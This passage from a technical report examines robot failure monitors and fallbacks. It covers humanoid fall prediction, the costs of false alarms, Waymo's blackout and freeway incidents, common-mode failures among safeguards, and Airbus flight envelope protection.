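| Entire last third, with nothing left out | 4.1% | 1.22 s |

Meng and colleagues highlight the 0.41-second warning, which has a false alarm rate below 0.1%. The pendulum hits the ground about 1.5 seconds after the push, so by 0.41 seconds before impact it already leans by about 24°, long after it could have kept its balance. An alarm 0.70 seconds before impact would also be too late. An alarm 1.22 seconds before impact would come about 0.2 seconds before recovery becomes impossible, but its 4.1% false alarm rate would mean a false alarm every half second on average if the errors were evenly spread. The stable steps in this test came from disturbed runs, so ordinary walking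 might cause fewer false alarms.

A protective falling policy can use 0.41 seconds to turn the robot so that its torso and elbows take the impact, and to lift its hands out of the way. Over more than 5,000 simulated falls, the policy reduced the average peak contact force to 1,279 N, from 4,036 N when the walking policy kept running. Protected parts such as the head and hands hit something in 0.7% of falls, compared with 56% in damping mode, a common emergency setting in which the joints only resist motion.

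On the physical robot, Meng and colleagues measured a peak impulse 22% lower than in damping mode, similar to the 18% reduction in simulation. The predictor raised no false alarms when they pushed the robot gently. But SafeFall works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, so it offers little help on stairs, where falls can do the most damage. The predictor also needs retraining for each new walking policy, although the falling policy worked with another walking policy without changes.

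Other work on soft falling leaves out the timing problem. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) tests a robot by deliberately putting it into unstable positions, and states that practical use would require a separate mechanism to predict such positions.

### Choosing between stopping and falling

Trying to stay upright for too long can be worse than falling early, because a robot that is still trying to balance may hit the ground in a bad position. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates whether the robot is still in the recoverable set of one fallback policy, which brings it to a standstill. A state counts as stoppable if, under that policy, the robot reaches a stable stand before it falls.

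Two networks estimate at every step whether the robot could stop successfully. One predicts the chance that a stop would succeed, and the other uses a reachability calculation based on the robot's height, tilt and speed. When a stop command arrives, the system checks the most recent estimates. If they all indicate that a stop would succeed, the robot stops. Otherwise, it goes into damping mode. The decision adds almost no delay because the estimates are made before the command arrives.

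Long and colleagues tested the stop policy from 179,650 simulated states taken from recordings of human motion, which differed from its training, and it succeeded in 96.4% of them. Success stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s, and the boundary of the recoverable set lay at around 2 to 3 m/s. The system approved 3.89% of the stops that would fail, and 99.78% of its approvals were correct. If these two approval figures refer to the same simulated states, the system must also have refused about a third of the stops that would have succeeded, and each refusal would have put the robot into damping mode unnecessarily.

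The estimates can also show how close a robot is to the point where it can no longer recover. In 590 simulated trials, the policy tried to stop near the riskiest moment of a recorded movement. It failed in 9 of the 510 trials with lower risk values and in 45 of the 50 with high ones.

A robot cannot stop in the middle of a flip, but it may still be able to land on its feet. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three policies: one performs the flip, one abandons it and tries to land upright, and one protects the head and hands in a fall. At every step, two predictors estimate the chances that the flip and landing policies would avoid a fall over a short period ahead. The system continues the flip if that seems likely enough to avoid a fall, switches to the landing policy if only that one does, and otherwise uses the fall policy. It never switches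 back during the same flip.

Each policy has its own deadline for taking over, so a robot that misses one may still meet the next. Ju and colleagues tested the three policies separately on a simulated G1 with four times the normal range of disturbances. The flip succeeded in 15% of runs, the landing policy kept the robot upright in 62%, and the protective policy kept the head off the ground in 96%.

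The false alarm limit determines how much of this time the system can use. Ju and colleagues allowed false alarms on at most 1% of stable runs, so the flip policy kept control until its predicted chance of avoiding a fall dropped to 20%. A looser limit would let the landing policy take over earlier, with more time to recover, but would interrupt more flips that would have succeeded.

The choice of training states affected the switching decision more than the network design, the length of the motion history and the choice of sensors combined. The predictors worked best when trained on the states in which each policy actually takes over. This dependence on training states is a weakness when the cause of the problem is new, because the time left for recovery may change. For example, a predictor that has learned how long a robot can wait on a floor with good grip will overestimate the time left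 on ice.

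## False alarms and the cost of stopping too often

A lower alarm threshold leaves more time for recovery but also makes the robot stop more often when nothing is wrong. When failures are rare, most stops can be needless even if the monitor is accurate.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one run in 1,000 fails, and a monitor flags 95% of failures and 5% of successes. Over 100,000 runs, the counts are:

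| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Run would fail | 95 | 5 |
| Run would succeed | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are genuine, so about 98% are false. Catching the five missed failures would barely change that share, but cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would make about half of the alarms genuine.

Failures are common in laboratory tests, which makes false alarms look like a smaller problem than they would be where failures are rare. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor on a physical robot caught 8 of 11 failures on a stove task and raised one false alarm in 8 successful runs, so eight of its nine alarms were correct. At the same detection and false alarm rates, but with one failure per 1,000 runs, more than 99% of its alarms would be false. Eight successful runs are also too few to estimate the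 false alarm rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 53%.

Long runs make matters worse. If each normal step has an independent probability e of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in n steps is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

At 50 steps a second, a monitor that wrongly flags one step in a million has a 3% chance of raising a false alarm in a ten-minute run and a 76% chance in an eight-hour shift. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, which lowers these figures somewhat.

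### Availability and the price of a stop

*Availability* is the share of the time a robot is needed during which it can work. If it works for an average time U between stops and takes an average time D to restart, then

availability = U / (U + D)

If a robot works for an hour between needless stops, it is available 92% of the time when each restart takes five minutes and 99.7% of the time when each takes ten seconds. How much a false alarm reduces availability therefore depends heavily on the fallback.

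Let M be the cost of a missed failure, F the cost of a needless stop and q the probability of failure given the monitor's current score. If stopping would prevent the failure, the robot should stop when

q · M > (1 − q) · F, or equivalently q > F / (F + M)

If a failure is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should stop whenever the probability of failure if it continues exceeds about 0.1%. This rule is right even though nearly all of the resulting stops may be needless.

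A similar comparison shows whether a monitor is worth having at all. If a share p of runs fail, and the monitor flags a share d of failures and f of successes, it pays for itself when

p · d · M > (1 − p) · f · F

For the monitor in the table, M has to be at least 53 times F. A conformal threshold limits f, but it does not depend on the costs or on p.

For unforeseen failures, the probability p is unknown. If a type of failure has never occurred in 3,000 runs, its true frequency could still be anywhere from near zero to about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Suppose a missed failure does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm (M = 100F) and the monitor would catch 95% of such failures. At one failure per 1,000 runs, the monitor could flag up to 9.5% of successful runs before its false alarms did more harm than it prevented. At one per 100,000, the limit is about 0.1%. The detection rate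 is also a guess for a failure that nobody has seen, so setting the threshold requires a judgement about how much caution is justified.

### When stopping costs more than failing

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, applied this kind of accounting to two vision-language-action models on simulated robot-arm tasks. They saved the full state of the simulator and policy at regular points, then restarted from each point to compare letting the policy continue with a short scripted recovery. They calculated the cost of a third response, stopping and starting again, from the run records. Its break-even false alarm rate is

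f* = p / (1 − p) · d · S / L

where S is the average running cost saved by stopping a failing run early, and L is the extra cost of stopping a good run, including the new attempt.

Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately could raise false alarms on only 2.0–3.3% of successful runs before it became worse than no monitor. Failures were common in these tests, at 66 of 481 runs for one of the policies. At one failure per 1,000 runs, the same calculation gives a limit of roughly 0.02%. A real monitor that checked whether the arm was still moving, set for a nominal 5% false alarm rate, did worse on the cost measure than no monitor. The real monitors passed on standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but passed on the cost measure in none of 15.

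These limits apply to harmless failures. Every failed run in the tests ran out of time, so an early stop saved only time. If failing meant breaking a glass or hitting a person, a much higher false alarm rate would be worth accepting.

### Kinds of needless alarm

Some needless alarms occur when nothing unusual has happened. For example, motion blur set off the monitor on the door-opening arm. Better sensors or smoothing can reduce these alarms.

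Other false alarms occur when conditions really are unusual but the policy would have coped, as Cassie did with the jug of water. Smoothing doesn't prevent these alarms because the unusual conditions last, so the monitor needs evidence about whether the policy can handle them.

An alarm can also correctly detect danger when the fallback is unnecessary. For example, a robot arm that is about to miss its grasp doesn't need to be stopped if it can try again. In 14 of the 66 failed runs, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found at least one point from which the policy would probably have succeeded at least half the time if it had continued. An alarm at that point would count as a correct detection because the original run failed, but stopping could have given up a good chance of success.

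### How often deployed robots ask for help

Published rates are scarce and use different units. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the share of time steps with an active intervention, averaged over runs. One 60-second stop therefore counts the same as ten 6-second stops, although the ten may annoy a supervisor far more. In *ARMADA* (2025), where people help robot arms and the policy learns from their corrections, the human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of further training. A comparison system's rate started lower and fell by 8.8 points.

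Robotaxis operate on a much larger scale, but their companies keep secret how often the cars stop or need remote help. All seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, refused to say how often remote staff help their cars. California requires companies to report stoppage events, which the California Public Utilities Commission's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* describes as cars "not moving when they should be". However, Waymo normally claims confidentiality for its figures.

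Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 cars. The cars provided over 400,000 rides a week, so agents had at most 1.8 minutes per ride on average. This limits the total amount of help but not the number of requests, since each can be very short.

Many of the requests that Waymo's cars send to remote agents are unnecessary in hindsight. Waymo explained in its February 2026 letter to Senator Markey that a car may ask for advice about an ambiguous situation even when it could confidently proceed, and that the car resolves the "vast majority" of requests itself before an agent answers. These extra requests do little harm as long as agents are available and the car can keep driving.

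### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a human agent that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

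Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the state regulator. The first traffic signals failed around noon but caused the cars no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its rides. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% ended with the car driving on autonomously, and staff had to retrieve the rest. Many of the cars could probably have crossed without help, but the figures don't prove it, because ordinary traffic caused some of the stops and Waymo says it cannot always tell whether a car needed the assistance it received.

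A backlog of requests can grow suddenly. If 20 agents each take 30 seconds per request, they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, waits are usually short, but at 60 the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits five minutes. A staffing plan based on the average request rate fails when one event triggers requests from hundreds of cars at once.

Each stop also does more harm when many cars stop at once. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars on the afternoon and evening of the outage, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a city transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called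 Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city says its records undercount the incidents and cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

The safety researcher Philip Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" and said it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and can now mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer of these requests. These changes deal with power cuts, but a different citywide event could still cause many cars to request help at once.

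### The freeway closures

A robotaxi company can also lose availability because its cars fail to stop. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

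Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but the state's motor vehicle department called the freeway service an imminent hazard because the cars had kept entering construction zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide that time too, and began to restore them only in late July.

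After the blackout, by contrast, Waymo resumed service the next day in most of the city. The cost M of a missed condition therefore has to include the weeks of service a company may lose afterwards, even if nobody is hurt. Raising the threshold until the cars rarely stop could reduce availability instead of increasing it.

### Fewer alarms or cheaper ones

One way to reduce false alarms is to require several threshold crossings in a row. If 1% of normal steps cross the threshold independently, the chance that three particular consecutive steps all cross it is one in a million. But errors tend to persist, and if each false crossing has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the chance rises to one in 400. Waiting also delays genuine alarms. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, used a comparison rule that requests help when an exploring robot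 moves less than 4 cm in 12 seconds. A 12-second wait is acceptable for a robot stuck in a tunnel but far too long for one that is falling over.

Developers can also require two signals to agree, as FIPER does. Suppose two independent monitors each catch 95% of failures and flag 5% of successes. Requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to 0.25% of successes but raises missed failures from 5% to about 10%. If one run in 1,000 fails, the share of alarms that are genuine rises from 2% to 27%. Real monitors often make the same errors, so the gain is usually smaller than in this example.

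Jiang and colleagues developed a system that tries to request help only when it is likely to be useful. The system learned from 134 simulated missions, with a penalty for each request that went unanswered while the robot made progress anyway. It reduced unnecessary requests and improved exploration, both in simulation and in a user study with a physical robot. But it estimates the value of help from past missions, so its estimates may be poor in a situation unlike any of them.

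A *graded response* makes the reaction match the risk. Suppose a failure costs 1,000, a stop costs 10 and slowing down costs 1 but halves the chance of failure. With a failure probability of q, the expected costs are:

| Response | Expected cost | Cheapest when q is |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1,000q | below 0.2% |
| Slow down | 1 + 500q | between 0.2% and 1.8% |
| Stop | 10 | above 1.8% |

Without the option to slow down, the robot would have to stop at 1%. Slowing down also gives the monitor more time to collect evidence, and halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. But a robot that covers a fifth of its route at half speed takes 20% longer to finish, and a slow car on a freeway can be a hazard.

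Fallbacks that do little harm and are easy to reverse reduce F directly. If each needless stop does a tenth as much harm, the robot can make ten times as many for the same total. A pause of a few seconds does little harm when an arm is working at a table, but the blackout showed that waiting in a junction does more. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that if a truck's request for help went unanswered, the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Even a mild intervention can do harm. The scripted recovery tested by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, in which the arm froze, sometimes released its grip and then drew back, created more chances of success in some conditions but fewer in others.

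### When people stop listening

An automatic fallback responds to every alarm in the same way, but people often respond less as alarms accumulate. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted volunteers during a task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine. About 90% of the volunteers matched their response rate to the share of genuine alarms. Suppose a robot's supervisor did the same when only 2% of alarms were genuine, and could not tell which ones. Even if the monitor caught 95% of failures, the supervisor would act on only about 2% of all failures. This extrapolates well beyond the rates in the experiment, and a supervisor who can check a camera image should do better.

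People also switch warnings off. In *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies – Are they used?*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2018) checked cars brought to dealerships for service. Front crash prevention was on in 93% of the cars that had it, but lane-keeping systems, which can warn drivers about harmless drifting, were on in only 51%. The study did not establish why drivers had turned them off, but annoyance is a likely reason. Because pilots might also switch off a system that bothered them, the designers of an automatic collision-avoidance system for fighter jets ranked avoiding interference with the pilot above preventing crashes.

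## Blind spots shared by policy, monitor and fallback

Monitors tend to make the same errors, so requiring two of them to agree prevents fewer false alarms than it would if their errors were independent. They also tend to miss the same failures, which has worse consequences. A *common-mode failure* occurs when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. For a robot, the most dangerous cause is one that makes the policy fail, goes undetected by the monitor and would also make the fallback controller fail.

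### Why miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose a robot has two safeguards, and each misses 1% of dangerous situations. If the misses are independent, both safeguards miss the same situation 0.01% of the time. The *beta-factor model* allows for shared causes. It splits each safeguard's miss rate q into a shared part βq, when both miss together, and an independent part (1 − β)q. The chance that both miss is then about

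βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If a tenth of each safeguard's misses have a shared cause, β is 0.1 and the probability that both safeguards miss is 0.1% + 0.008%, or about 0.11%. That is roughly ten times the probability if their misses were independent. A third safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared 0.1% would remain.

Engineers often have to guess β, and they may guess too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations and recommends values of 11–20% for equipment such as valves and gas detectors, where an industry handbook had used 5–7%. At 20%, the two safeguards in the example would miss the same 0.21% of dangerous situations. These values are for groups of similar hardware, so they are of little use for estimating β for a neural network and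 its monitor.

Safeguards can also fail together without sharing any parts or code. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that some situations are harder than others for every design. Suppose a tenth of dangerous situations are hard, and each safeguard misses 9.1% of the hard ones and 0.1% of the rest. Each still misses 1% overall. Even if the misses are independent within each group, both safeguards miss 0.083% of all situations, eight times the simple product. In general, when two safeguards find the same situations hard,

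chance that both miss = q² + variance of the miss rate across situations

Ice is a hard case because it takes away the grip that both the policy and the fallback need, and the monitor can misclassify it as wet concrete.

### One simulator used three times

Developers can use the same simulator to train a robot's policy, to generate the normal runs or failure labels for its monitor, and to train or test its fallback. Any effect the simulator lacks is then missing from all three.

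Suppose the example four-legged robot was trained in a simulator that models every floor as a hard, fixed surface, and it walks onto a loose rug. The policy has never learned to cope with a surface that slides and bunches up. The monitor learned from simulated falls which postures are dangerous, so it does not flag the robot's current posture, which was harmless in the simulator. The fallback lowers the body by sliding the feet outwards, which always worked in simulation, but on the rug a foot catches and the robot tips over.

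A monitor based on prediction errors has a better chance of detecting the rug, because the rug makes the motion differ from the simulator's prediction. But motion on ordinary floors also differs somewhat from the prediction, so developers have to set the threshold above that normal error. The monitor can then miss the first signs of trouble.

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) describes an aircraft-taxiing system that relies on one flight simulator, X-Plane, for the camera images that steer the aircraft. Chakraborty and colleagues use the same images to find failures, then train a detector on those failures to trigger the fallback. They vary the time of day and the cloud cover, in six combinations. Their equations of motion assume a constant speed and ignore skidding, so an icy runway would be missing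 from both the search for failures and the detector's training data.

### A monitor that learns from simulated stops

PRISM, a method published in March 2026, shows how much a monitor can depend on its simulator. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, developed it for a Unitree G1 humanoid that picks up an object from a cart, carries it to another place and puts it down. The fallback brings the robot to a stable standing pose. The monitor estimates the chance that this would succeed from the current state x:

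V(x) = P(the robot reaches the pose in time without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint-limit violation, if the fallback starts at x)

A state is *safely stoppable* if V(x) is high enough, so the monitor is estimating the fallback's recoverable set.

Sun and colleagues label each state by copying it into a simulator and running the fallback from there. The state is safe if the robot reaches the standing pose and unsafe if it falls or hits something. Each run gives only one of these two labels, but a network trained on thousands of them learns how often the fallback succeeds from similar states. Collecting these labels on hardware would damage the robot, and nobody can reset a physical robot to an arbitrary mid-stride state.

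Most states are clearly safe, so PRISM takes more samples where the current monitor makes its largest errors. In simulation, a monitor trained on about 7,300 labelled states chosen this way detected 87.9% of unsafe states, compared with 78.3% for one trained on about 7,200 evenly spaced states. Better sampling makes the monitor match the simulator more closely, but it cannot correct errors in the simulator.

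Sun and colleagues also changed the simulated physics after training one monitor. The table gives their results.

| Change in the simulator | States where the stop failed | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| Joint damping or motor gains | 30.1–30.3% | 88.0–88.2% | 92.0–92.2% |
| Lower friction | 30.7% | 86.5% | 92.0% |
| Higher friction | 36.8% | 74.7% | 91.5% |

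Raising friction beyond its default range made the fallback fail more often and the monitor miss more of those failures. The calculated share of all tested states in which the fallback would fail and the monitor reported no danger rose from 3.4% to 9.3%. Among the states the monitor classed as safe, the share that were actually unsafe rose from 5% to 14%.

Sun and colleagues' explanation is that a foot normally slips slightly during a sudden stop, which absorbs some of the robot's motion. On a very grippy floor, the foot sticks and the robot tips over the foot's edge. A developer worried only about ice would have tested low friction and missed this failure. The simulator had a friction setting, so high friction could at least be tested, but it cannot be used to test an effect it leaves out, such as the loose rug.

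PRISM includes a partial remedy. A policy moves differently in simulation than on hardware, so purely simulated runs contain the wrong mix of speeds and postures. For the physical robot, Sun and colleagues therefore started the simulated stops from states logged on the real machine. That leaves only the mismatch during the stop, which they try to cover by varying the simulation's physical parameters.

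On five real runs kept out of training, the monitor recognised 94.1% of unsafe states but would have raised a false alarm in 30.0% of safe ones. The researchers accept this because a false alarm is much less serious than a broken robot.

The starting states in this test were real, but the labels again came from simulated stops, so the 94.1% measures how well the monitor agrees with the simulator. If the real floor has more grip than the simulated one, the simulator may label a state safe when the real robot would trip. If the monitor also labels that state safe, the test counts its answer as correct.

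As an independent check, developers could hang the real robot in a safety harness and trigger the fallback from states that the monitor classes as safe. If the fallback stopped the robot successfully in all of 300 trials, developers could be 95% confident that its failure rate in those conditions is below about 1%.

### The claim to meet a safety standard

Sun and colleagues argue that the monitor can satisfy safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2), the second of four levels in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems. They base this on the monitor's accuracy in simulation at different alarm thresholds.

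| Threshold α | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 99.38% | 62.05% |
| 0.49 | 98.44% | 78.56% |
| 0.51 | 96.46% | 88.32% |
| 0.53 | 94.05% | 93.58% |
| 0.55 | 89.14% | 96.82% |
| 0.57 | 81.52% | 98.86% |

The paper defines α as the lowest acceptable chance of a successful stop, so a higher α should catch more unsafe states. In the table, a higher α catches fewer, so α there is probably a threshold on the estimated chance of failure. Moving the threshold by only 0.10 changes the share of missed unsafe states from 0.6% to 18.5%. A small shift in the network's output under new conditions could therefore greatly change how many unsafe states it misses.

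The SIL 2 argument is based on the top row, where the monitor recognises more than 99% of unsafe states. According to NTNU's course text *Concepts and Requirements*, a safety function needed at most once a year meets SIL 2 if its average probability of dangerous failure is between 0.1% and 1% each time it is needed. A miss rate of 0.62% falls within that range.

But a walking humanoid would need its monitor far more often than once a year, and for systems used that often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. The SIL 2 limit is one per million hours. If the robot approached an unsafe state once an hour and the monitor missed 0.62% of those approaches, the monitor would fail about 0.006 times an hour, roughly 6,000 times the limit.

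The standard also covers the whole safety function, from the sensors to the motors that carry out the stop, while the 99% covers only the monitor's classification. Developers must meet separate requirements for hardware, software and *systematic* failures. Systematic failures, such as a wrong friction model, have a definite cause that only a change to the design or procedures can remove. The SIL 2 claim therefore does not follow from the table. At that threshold, the robot would also raise an alarm in 38% of safe states.

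The standard's usual allowance for shared causes would not fill this gap, because it covers hardware faults, not effects missing from a simulator. IEC (2010), the guidance issued with the standard, gives a method for estimating the impact of hardware-related common causes. IEC (2025), a draft of the next edition, again describes beta-factor methods for hardware.

### Programs that fail together

The best-known experiment on independent failure comes from software engineering. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. This should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

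Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on one million more. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed together. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

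About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, several programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0° and forgot 180°. Programs could also fail on the same input because of different mistakes, since some inputs were difficult in several ways.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose the method, and three of his former students objected that the programmers were students working without a strict development process, that the problem was small and that the testing was inadequate. Their own experiment had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

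*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that a vote fails when programs fail on the same input, whether or not their faults are identical, and that the critics had not published a test of this. A later NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, also found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson had never concluded that the method was useless. In their experiment, voting among three programs cut the failure rate from about 700 per million inputs to about 40, though it would have fallen to about one if failures had been independent.

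*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages from the original specification. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Voting still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131.

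Voting among programs helps less when they all come from one language model. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) evaluates programs from 12 language models on 224 problems. Voting achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model.

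These experiments show that separate development is weak evidence of independent failure, but they do not give a value of β for robots, because a policy, a monitor and a fallback do different jobs. Testing for independence directly is hard when failures are rare. To confirm that two safeguards jointly miss no more than 0.01% of dangerous situations, developers would need about 30,000 such situations without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

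### Ways to share less

Developers could test the fallback in a second simulator written by another team. This would expose some errors, but both teams may leave out the same effects because those effects are hard to model, just as separate programmers made mistakes with the same geometry.

Data from the physical robot give the monitor information that does not depend on a simulator. Xu and colleagues set their alarm thresholds on successful runs of real robot arms. But such data still come from the same laboratory as the developers' other tests there, with the same floor, lighting and objects. A monitor such as FIPER also uses features from the policy's own image encoder, so if the encoder ignores a glass door, the monitor may miss it too. Real data also contain few failures, which is why PRISM uses simulation.

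Separate sensors help when the policy's perception fails. In the collision during the *Agile But Safe* tests, the value network relied on the vision output that had missed the obstacle. A separate laser scanner might have detected it. Different sensors can still share a power supply or the program that processes their readings, and Littlewood and Rushby warn that this processing can be a single weak point in an otherwise diverse system. Identical sensors protect even less against environmental conditions, since ice can block all of an aircraft's speed sensors at once.

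Engineers can also derive a check from basic physics. A foot that carries weight should not move over the ground, and its speed is

foot speed = body speed + speed of the foot relative to the body

A monitor can detect slipping by calculating how fast the supporting foot moves over the ground. If the body moves forward at 1.0 m/s and the joints move the foot backward relative to the body at 1.4 m/s, the foot is sliding backward at 0.4 m/s. This check uses no training data or friction coefficient, so a wrong friction setting in the simulator cannot affect it. But it relies on the same joint sensors and body speed estimate as the rest of the robot. Many legged robots estimate body speed by assuming that the supporting foot is not slipping, so the calculated foot speed is always close to zero and the check never fires. On these robots, the check needs another measure of body speed, such as one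 from a camera that tracks the ground.

A fallback that needs little modelling offers the strongest protection where one exists. Littlewood and Rushby show that multiplication can be valid again if the second safeguard is simple enough to be free of critical design faults. Let p_A be the chance that the complex safeguard fails when needed, and p_B the chance that the simple one contains any such fault at all. If both values are known, then

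chance that both fail ≤ p_A · p_B

This holds because a faultless safeguard works in hard situations as well as easy ones. With p_A = 0.1% and p_B = 1%, the limit is 0.001%. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has a suitable arrangement. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of software, the second system is hard-wired and much simpler, and either can shut down the reactor. In practice, assessors are unsure of both probabilities, and one mistaken belief can make both estimates too low.

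The brakes on an industrial arm come close to this ideal because they need no camera, friction model or trained network. A standing humanoid has no equally simple fallback. But even the arm's brakes share every blind spot of the monitor if they engage only after an alarm. The designers may also have been wrong to assume that stopping is safe, for example if the arm has trapped someone.

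## Aircraft flight envelope protection and its degraded control laws

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air when a sensor fails, so its fallback has to keep it flying. Airbus has built such fallbacks into its airliners since the A320 of 1988. In these *fly-by-wire* aircraft, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers also keep the aircraft inside its *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it stays controllable and intact. Airbus says that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% in the latest generations of airliners with this protection, although newer aircraft also differ in other ways.

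### What normal law prevents

A *control law* is the rule by which the computers turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. When everything works, the aircraft flies in *normal law*. The most important limit is on the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift until the airflow separates from the wing and the wing *stalls*, losing much of its lift.

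SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* gives the limits for the A330, a long-haul airliner.

| Quantity | What normal law does |
|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Holds it below the stalling angle, even with the stick fully back |
| Speed | Raises the nose above the maximum operating speed and weakens nose-down commands |
| Pitch | Limits it to 30° nose-up and 15° nose-down |
| Bank | Allows up to 67° with full stick, and returns to 33° when the pilot lets go |
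| Load factor (lift divided by weight) | Keeps it within the limits in the aircraft's manual |

Like a safety filter, the protection limits the result whatever made the pilot move the stick.

### The steps down

Flight envelope protection needs working sensors, computers and control surfaces. When the computers detect that too many of these have failed, they switch to a simpler control law.

| Law | What the aircraft loses | Examples of triggers |
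|---|---|---|
| Alternate 1 | Pitch limits and full stall protection; a stall warning takes over | A fault in one elevator; loss of the flap position sensors |
| Alternate 2 | Also bank limits, and in some cases all protection against stalling and overspeed | Faults in two air-data units or two inertial units; failure of both engines |
| Direct | All protections and automatic trim | Failure of all three inertial units or all three primary computers; faults in both elevators |

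Below direct law, a mechanical backup lets the pilots hold the aircraft level with the rudder pedals and the stabiliser trim while the computers restart. Airbus says the normal-law protections survive any single system failure. This doesn't quite match SKYbrary's list, which includes a single elevator fault, so one of the two descriptions is probably simplified.

The computers detect most sensor faults by comparing readings. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority BEA, describes how the A330 does this with its three airspeed readings. Normally the computers use the middle one. If one strays too far from the other two, they reject it and average the rest. With readings of 272, 270 and 180 knots, for example, they would reject the 180 and use 271. If the remaining two then disagree, the computers reject both and switch to alternate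 2 law.

Comparison fails if all three probes go wrong together, so the computers also check how fast the chosen value changes. A fall of more than 30 knots in one second also triggers alternate 2. That would be a deceleration of about 1.6 g, far more than an airliner in cruise can produce, so the reading must be wrong even if the probes agree.

### Air France 447

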